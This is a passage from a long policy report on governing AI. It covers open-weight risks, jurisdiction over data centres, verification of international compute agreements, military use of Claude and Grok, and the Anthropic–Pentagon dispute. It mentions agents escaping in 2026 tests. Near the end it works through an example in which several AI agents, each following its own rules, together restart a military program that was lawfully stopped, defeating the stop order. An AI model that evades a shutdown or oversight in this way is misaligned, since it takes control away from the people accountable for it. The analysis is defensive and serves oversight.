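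The lead that closed developers hold may not give governments enough time to restrict dangerous open models. Some people expect dangerous behaviour to appear first in the strongest models, inside closed companies that will recognise it and warn everyone before open models catch up. But a company may keep quiet, or doubt what it has seen because experts don't agree on what evidence would prove a serious danger. Even after a clear warning, a single developer that kept publishing weights could make the dangerous ability available to everyone. Governments would then have only a few months to agree on a worldwide restriction and enforce it. Banning possession of the weights would probably require severe penalties and intrusive searches of private computers, which few countries would accept.

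A better reply is that careful developers can use their stronger models to defend against uncontrolled ones, so having some well-controlled powerful models would make the world safer even if other people ran theirs recklessly. This seems right but incomplete, because a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software does not help until the hospital installs the fix.

The known breakouts of summer 2026 came from tests by large companies and a government institute, which is not much comfort. Those organisations kept records and published what they found, whereas a careless user of an open model might never notice that an agent had escaped.

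The complaint is too strong if it covers emergency response, because most containment measures do not need the developer's help. It is more accurate about prevention, because no authority can make everyone with a copy of the model take precautions.

### The case for openness

Openness gives customers more choice and makes AI cheaper, including for attackers. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and other companies can run the same weights and compete with Moonshot on price. In the July tests, AISI estimated that a long run of a hacking exercise cost about $85 with two Claude models and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

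Researchers can also examine an open-weight model without permission. Sceptics can repeat the developer's safety tests and study the model's internal workings, as AISI's transparency researchers do. By contrast, METR could not run the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

Private copies also make their users less dependent on foreign suppliers. A ministry can run an open model without sending its data abroad, and the developer cannot later change or discontinue that copy. This independence has become more valuable since the June US directive on withdrawing commercial models from foreign users. The benefit is hard to separate from the danger, because if Moonshot could recall Kimi from criminals, it could also take it away from a hospital, perhaps on Beijing's orders.

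An open model may be the only one that will help people under attack, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused their forensic work. Filters meant to stop hackers can easily block investigators too, because the code and commands an intruder leaves behind look much like an attack.

Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, has argued that the danger of releasing them is exaggerated. Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it, and now expects a turbulent and expensive period as the industry changes how it handles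 software.

It is fair to hold people to their predictions of disaster, but a month or two is a short test, and successful intruders often stay hidden for longer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) also gives some reason for concern. In that study, GLM-5.3 examined fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded. The attack worked on six recent releases of the browser. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

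On this evidence, open release has so far made more frequent attacks possible without causing a collapse, and its benefits may well outweigh that harm. Biology is a harder case because a software update cannot repair people's immune systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, did not refuse any of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses that it was given by the organisation SaferAI.

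### Which rules could bind a developer abroad?

| Option | Who would have to act | Effect on a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules before release | The developer | Strong in its home country; elsewhere, depends on its sales and assets there |
| Duties on hosting sites | Websites that distribute weights | No direct effect, but fewer ways to reach users |
| Limits on compute | Chip makers, exporters, cloud companies | Indirect, through its suppliers |
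| Stronger defences | Software companies, hospitals, governments | None, and none needed |

China could order Moonshot to test its models and hold back dangerous ones. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies, but a fine matters only to a company with European business to lose. Even if the EU's AI Office made a company withdraw a model from the market, copies already downloaded would remain.

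A pre-release rule could usefully require developers to wait longer between offering a model online and publishing its weights. Moonshot waited twelve days with Kimi. AISI published its results on the model on 8 December, almost five weeks after the weights came out. If Moonshot had waited that long, outsiders could have tested Kimi while it could still be held back, and software companies could have used it to find and repair flaws in their products. Governments can already test any open model without the developer's consent, which gives them independent information, but too late to affect the release.

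A government could require hosting sites on its territory to refuse very capable models that nobody had tested independently. People could still get the weights from a site in another country or directly from one another, much as they do with pirated films, so the requirement would mainly slow casual users. It should apply only to the most capable models, because it would otherwise burden harmless projects that share weights on the same sites.

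A government can limit a foreign developer's compute without the developer's agreement by stopping domestic companies from selling it chips. Despite US export controls, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading closed models. Once a model's weights are public, limits would also have to apply to running it. Goemans and colleagues list cloud companies among the places where governments could intervene. A cloud company might notice a customer running thousands of agents, but it would probably miss an attack that costs $42. The customer could also rent computers in a country that does not enforce such limits.

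Stronger defences protect against attacks using any AI model, whoever made it. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this advice to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people.

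The Firefox experiment suggests one practical measure, shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Closed developers can help by giving defenders early access to their strongest models while the gap lasts. In biology, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which works whether the customer got advice from Kimi, a stolen model or a textbook.

The least prepared organisations are often least able to afford improvements. A small hospital may run medical equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. Replacing it could take years, far longer than any lag yet measured between open and closed models. The hospital had no say in Moonshot's decision to release open weights, and its government has no easy way to make Moonshot pay.

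## Data centres abroad and in orbit, and agreements to inspect them

Anyone can copy a downloadable model, but each copy runs on computers in a particular place, and a large operation needs a data centre. Several governments may have a legal claim to the same data centre without any of them being both able and willing to switch it off. A developer can't settle which government prevails or inspect a rival's computers in another country. Only states can do those things, and in most cases they would have to agree first.

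### Legal claims and practical control

International law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction, a state's legal authority to make and apply rules. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens in its territory, including at any data centre there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. A state may also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, which some lawyers treat as part of the territorial principle.

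A state may not enforce its orders in another country without that country's consent. A state usually has practical control over a data centre on its own territory, because its police can enter the building and disconnect the machines. If its claim rests on the company's nationality, it acts through the company's directors and bank accounts at home. If its claim rests only on the data centre's effects, it may have no practical control.

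### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Many governments want data centres on their own soil because they expect to control them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson and colleagues examined who runs such facilities. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centres or supercomputers. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. After checking the entries by hand, they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity, which few projects disclose.

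| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Local company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

When a foreign company runs a data centre, its home government and the host government both have a claim over it. Richardson and colleagues estimate that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of data centres, measured by investment. That figure seems to include Chinese companies' data centres inside China, and without them it falls to about 49 per cent. The share could be as high as 85 per cent if every unknown operator were foreign. None of these figures covers claims by the countries where the users live.

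The US government has the widest potential reach. By another estimate, 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and US companies run about 48 per cent of the rest. The government may therefore have a claim to about 76 per cent of the world's capacity. It also has some influence over the supply of chips, since every AI project whose chips researchers could identify used American designs.

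These figures are rough. A search for "sovereign" projects favours those that governments like to announce, and some planned projects may never open. China publishes little about its data centres, which probably inflates the American share. The data are also more than two years old.

### A firm from A, a data centre in B and users in C

Suppose a firm from country A runs a model in country B and sells access to users in country C. Criminals in C use the model to hack into hospitals, the firm ignores complaints, and C's government wants the model stopped.

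| Country | Ground for its claim | What it could do | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nationality | Order the firm to stop and prosecute directors who refuse | The firm has broken no law in A |
| B | Territory | Send police to disconnect the machines | B wants to keep the investment |
| C | Effects | Block the service and freeze the firm's assets in C | Users evade the block, and the firm keeps no assets there |

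C can order its internet companies to block the service within hours, but criminals can disguise their location or route their requests through another country. If the firm earns a fifth of its revenue in C, the threat of losing that market may be enough to make it cooperate. Otherwise C has to ask A or B for help. A is probably the better choice, because the firm can stop the model with a command, whereas police in B might have to seize machines that other customers also use. Formal requests for legal help between countries often take months, and a government may refuse if the conduct is legal under its own law.

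Orders can also conflict: country A might tell the firm to stop while country B, whose tax office uses the same model, forbids it to. If the firm rents its machines from a company based in a fourth country, C can ask that country to order the company to cut the firm off. If every government C asks refuses, the result is a loss of jurisdictional control, even though the data centre's location is known.

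### Data centres in orbit

Putting a data centre in orbit does not remove it from national law, even though no state may claim territory in outer space. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every major space power has joined, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, much as a state does over a ship that flies its flag. Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies.

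Under a later convention, only a "launching" state can register a satellite, meaning one that launches it, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one will register it. An orbital data centre should therefore have one state with clear authority over it, unlike many data centres on Earth. The operator's home country and the users' countries can still claim authority too.

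Enforcement is harder. The state of registry can withdraw the operator's licence, prosecute its managers or order it to shut the satellite down, but it cannot send police aboard or cut off the electricity, which comes from the satellite's own solar panels. If the managers are abroad, or a hijacker has locked them out, the state has to cut the satellite's links with the ground. This is harder if the ground stations are in several countries or the satellite can pass data to other satellites by laser.

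Other states can do even less. Country C has no right to take over a satellite registered elsewhere, and shooting it down would scatter debris across other satellites' orbits. A company might look for a lenient state of registry, as shipowners do, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check whether that state supervises the company. A 1972 convention makes launching states liable for damage caused by their space objects, but lawyers could dispute whether that covers a cyberattack by software on board.

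Very little computing hardware for data centres was in orbit by early 2026. In May 2025, China launched the first 12 satellites of a computing network that is supposed to grow to 2,800. That November, the US start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and later trained a very small language model on it. The announced plans are far larger. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators to approve up to a million data-centre satellites, and Google intends to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

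Large orbital data centres would be difficult to hide. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts of power, which would take roughly 25,000 square metres of solar panels, or three and a half football pitches. Governments could count the chips before launch, and they would be difficult to smuggle away afterwards. But inspectors couldn't visit, so any device for monitoring the chips' computations would have to be launched with them.

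### Counting the chips

In the example, C depends on the goodwill of A and B. An agreement could commit all three in advance, for instance to ban training runs above a certain size that lack approved safeguards. Each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could locate AI chips, check training runs and test whether a model is the one its owner says it is.

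Each country would first declare its chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. An agency could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre.

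A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message, and the chip would reply using a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be no more than about 100 kilometres away. The method would reveal only a chip's approximate location, which governments might find easier to accept than a visit. But anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to impersonate the chip.

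Finding undeclared chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal power, needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones.

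### Checking training runs and running models

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of every job. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They would then work out whether the computing time they had not checked was enough for a forbidden training run.

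If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chip time in a data centre with 20,000 H100s, 720,000 chip-hours remain unchecked in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is enough for about 10²⁴ operations. A developer could not reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations in one month of unchecked time, but could do so by spreading a training run over ten months. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unchecked time over the whole agreement, and across data centres, because developers are getting better at splitting a training run between sites.

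Scher and Thiergart consider limits on connection speed especially promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. An agreement could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. The chips could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

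Inspectors checking a running model would need to know that it was the one they had tested. Some Nvidia chips have a protected area that runs only approved code and hides the data from outsiders. The two sides could use this area to compare the models' weights without revealing them. They would also have to keep the weights from leaving the building, so this part of the scheme cannot cover open-weight models.

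| Task | Possible with existing technology | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Inspections, cameras and factory records | Chips that report their location and resist tampering |
| Check training runs | Slow links between groups of chips, after minor changes | Computers both sides trust; a secure add-on for existing chips |
| Check running models | Basic protected areas on some chips | Protection against state hackers; monitoring of every copy |

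Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure add-on in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The add-on would record what a chip was doing or control which other chips it could contact. They expected most other methods to need years of research. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that the solutions for monitoring known chips were still not finalised. Governments that wanted an agreement now would have to rely mainly on inspectors inside data centres.

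### Nuclear precedents

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Belfield's International AI Agency would similarly help countries share the benefits of AI and check that their national rules for frontier models met a common standard. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI testing institutes and later try out inspections of data centres.

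Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and have accepted IAEA inspections, while five countries that already had them kept them. Belfield proposes a counterpart, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if the new agency had approved that country's rules. The agency would check whether the country complied, and the agreement would give the country a reason to comply.

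Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, the small number of manufacturers. Each item on the main international list of nuclear-related exports has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But inspectors can measure and seal uranium, whereas a chip looks the same whether it is doing permitted or forbidden work. Model weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied.

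The promise of chips also has the least influence over the countries that matter most. It gives a small country with no chip industry a strong reason to join, but the United States designs the chips, and China has shown that it can manage without free access to them. Countries can also refuse to join, or join and later withdraw. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

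*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. The treaty set detailed limits on both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases. This seems a better model for the two leading AI powers, because neither has to accept permanent inferiority or depend on the other for supplies. An agency like Belfield's could still bring in all the other countries.

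The United States might not need a treaty if it could keep every other country far behind. Scher and Thiergart accept that it could then control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while. Keeping that lead would require strict export controls and very good protection against theft. Neither condition holds today, since Chinese models are only months behind and US developers are still vulnerable to state hackers.

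### US–China talks in 2026

The US and China have begun with a much smaller step than START. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Within a week, after Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both sides agreed to set up the system and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

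Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack by Washington, and a prompt call could correct the mistake. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took a week to discover its own role in the attack on Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

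Political support for anything stronger is doubtful. Three days after the agreement, President Donald Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the broadcaster NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China.

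The two countries do share some of the concern. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, warns that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". Singhal, who quotes the passage, thinks it goes further than the equivalent European and Californian texts. The framework is official guidance and carries no penalties of its own. It gives diplomats common ground to start from but does not entitle foreign inspectors to enter Chinese data centres.

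### Secrecy

An inspector who enters a rival's best data centre might steal a model or learn what the armed forces use it for. The strictest plans for protecting model weights from foreign states would keep almost everyone out of the building.

Some checks reveal few secrets, however. Inspectors can count chips and measure connections without reading any code. Under START, each side could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning the design. Protected areas on chips are meant to allow similar checks on software, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. For now, states would probably have to choose between simple checks that reveal little and fuller ones that expose valuable secrets.

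### Cheating and falling hardware needs

A state could also build a secret data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The state would still have to obtain the chips, supply up to 100 megawatts of power and keep the staff quiet. Inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers would make discovery more likely. But detection deters cheating only if other countries respond, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what the response should be.

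How much a hidden data centre matters depends on the agreed limit. Four of the proposals compared would set an absolute ceiling on training, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden H100s would take about three days to reach the lowest ceiling, a month to reach the middle one and eight years to reach the highest.

A high ceiling is therefore easier to enforce, but it will not stay safe for long. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take an eighth as many in two years. The hidden data centre could then train it in about one year instead of eight, without exceeding the ceiling. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would make smaller hidden sites more dangerous.

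One answer is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. These checks would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and inspectors would find little evidence of a small team working on a good idea. A limit on chip production would be easier to check and would slow the growth of the world's stock of chips, but it would not stop people from using existing chips more efficiently.

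*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a pause in frontier AI could last. In the model, a country keeps to the agreement only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from cooperating. A trailing country learns partly by copying the leader, which helps less as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead longer than its initial lead suggests. But as computing power grows, a secret project can reach the leader's level sooner, and others have less time to respond.

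In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. This figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast for any real treaty, but it is shorter than the two years Scher and Thiergart allowed for designing and testing their quickest chip add-on. Governments that might want such an agreement would therefore do better to pay for the equipment before they start negotiating.

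## Military use that the developer cannot see

Under international agreements, governments would check how others use AI, but governments are also customers and keep some of their uses secret. A developer that supplies a model for classified military work can choose how to train the model and whether to sell it, but learns little about what the military then does with it. In 2026 the US military chose targets in Iran with the help of a system that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children.

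### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. ProPublica reports that a week after the strike, President Trump said, without giving evidence, that it was "done by Iran". US officials have since told several news organisations that American forces were responsible. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry.

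The fullest account of those findings comes from officials who described them to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays their account that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and that US databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main database used for targeting.

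People disagree about how much AI contributed. The targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. The officials told Bloomberg that the causes included heavy reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and hurried timelines. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

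These accounts can be reconciled. The database error was years old and could have misled someone planning the strike by hand. But Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor, which leaves less time to question an entry. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though many teams presumably worked at once. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

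The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. At that scale, even one mistake per 1,000 targets would mean that US forces hit 13 wrong places. More automation might have prevented this strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

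### Claude, Grok and the final decision

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Maven ran Claude at the start of the war. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before the strike, but removing them from military systems was to take up to six months.

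Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, disclosed in a June court filing that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, ran in Maven alongside Claude. According to Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley said that Grok helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days, but he did not explain how. Nobody has publicly shown that either model handled the Minab target. A language model might have ranked targets, summarised intelligence about the site, or done paperwork unrelated to the school, and its developer's share of the responsibility would differ in each case.

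Amodei said in June that the military's use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has only minutes and works from the same faulty record as the machine. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate.

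### What the developer can still control

Most customers' requests pass through Anthropic's own service, but the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a special version on other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov still scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. The limits on military use exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, which let it support classified projects but did not let it see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov.

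Even with full access, a developer would have too much text for its staff to read. Stanley said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, roughly 1.5 billion words. Reading all of it would take about 12,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Any real monitoring would have to be largely automatic, with cleared staff to follow up on the alarms.

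Trained refusals work on any network, because the developer trains the model before handing it over. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But a model can refuse a harmful request only if it can detect the harm. An analyst can ask for a summary of activity at a set of coordinates without mentioning a missile, and the model cannot detect that a database is ten years out of date.

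A contract can forbid particular uses. Even if the developer can't check compliance, the ban gives the customer's staff a clear rule to cite and gives the developer grounds to end the contract if a violation comes to light. Terms that require the customer to share information might do more good. A military customer could agree to tell the developer whenever the developer's model had contributed to civilian deaths, and what kind of mistake the model had made, without revealing the operation. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them, but a developer could offer these features without being asked.

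The surest way for a developer to keep its model out of a war is to refuse to sell it to the military. The military can still use another company's model, and refusing can be expensive, as it was for Anthropic.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude the company as a risk to the military's supply chain or consider compelling it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

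The government argues that decisions about how the armed forces fight belong to leaders whom voters can remove, not to a software company's executives. If every supplier set its own rules of war, what soldiers could do would depend on whose software the military had bought. The Pentagon also worried about reliability. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an essential supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

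Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He defended the two bans by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

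The claim about reliability is empirical, so testers with security clearances who worked for neither organisation could have measured how often Claude made mistakes. The objection to surveillance concerns what the law should allow, so it would stand even if Claude worked perfectly. Congress has a better claim to settle that question than either a company or the officials who would carry out the surveillance. Until Congress acts, "lawful" surveillance includes methods that older laws did not foresee and so do not prohibit, and a company can reasonably decline to help with them.

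The government has a strong argument for ending the contract, since no department should have to rely on a supplier whose terms it rejects, but a much weaker one for punishing the company. Neither ban would have protected the school in Minab, where, according to Amodei, a person made the final decision.

### How a state can compel or exclude a developer

| Power | What it allows | Outcome in 2026 |
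|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing | Choosing another supplier | Nobody disputed it |
| Presidential directive | Telling federal agencies to stop using a product | A district court found it to be unlawful retaliation |
| Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Restricting or excluding a company from defence contracts as a supply-chain risk | The same court set the designation aside on 27 August |
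| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Removing a product from the department's systems, including those its contractors supply | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September |
| Defense Production Act | Compelling a company to supply what national security requires | Hegseth threatened to use it |

The Pentagon used both supply-chain laws against Anthropic, and the two courts reached different conclusions about why. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had punished the company for criticising them. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. The department kept negotiating afterwards and told the company "we are very close here". The court also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated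 to defence.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The judges held, two to one, that the law covers anyone who might alter a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the model is installed, but the judges answered that the company shapes every new version through training and that the military cannot use old versions forever.

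On that reasoning, almost any developer that updates its models could count as a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

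A developer in the United States can therefore still refuse, but it may lose far more than one contract. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business. Compelling a developer to cooperate might achieve less than excluding it, because a government can seize a finished model more easily than it can make unwilling researchers train the next one well.

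### When the state cannot stop its own systems

The Pentagon can also become too dependent on a supplier. Stanley made his disclosure about Grok in an air-pollution case. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, had sued over 27 gas turbines in Mississippi that power xAI's data centres, alleging that the company had installed them without the required permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and Stanley warned that hindering xAI's work on Grok would impair the military's ability to do its job. If judges accept such arguments, a company that makes itself essential to the military may escape ordinary laws.

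*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* examines a more extreme failure, in which a government keeps its legal powers and may still own the computers, but cannot make one of its own AI programs stay off. In its worked example, the executive has lawfully stopped a high-risk military program. Five AI agents manage the computers around it, handling planning, scheduling, cyber defence, user identities and restarting important programs.

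Each agent follows rules that seem sensible. The scheduling agent classifies the stopped program as critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order covers only copies that existed when the official gave it, so the restarting agent may run the new one. Alternatively, the planning agent marks the program as critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags the official as missing from an emergency list of commanders. The flag cancels the order, and the program restarts. The official record still shows the program as stopped.

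From the starting position, no single agent can undo the order, so someone who reviewed the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. But 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can undo it. The emergency rules that allow this have four parts, and a different office is responsible for each. No part is dangerous alone, but seven of the 16 possible combinations are.

Officials who discover the problem can repeat the stop order, but the agents can restart the program again. To make the stop last, officials can revoke the restarting agent's authority before or when they repeat the order, though that agent could then no longer restart legitimate programs either. Alternatively, designers can deny the agents any power to cancel a stop, make each stop apply to the program's copies and successors, and set the computers to block any program whose status or origin they cannot verify. This last measure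 could block legitimate defence software during an outage.

The researchers worked out this example by hand from invented rules, so it is not evidence that any real military has the flaw. The example also doesn't include a dominant supplier, though the paper lists dependence on one as another route to the same loss of control. To address both routes, a military needs an off switch that neither its AI agents nor its suppliers control, and the ability to change suppliers before an emergency. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, which is a long time in a war.

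### Who can check the state

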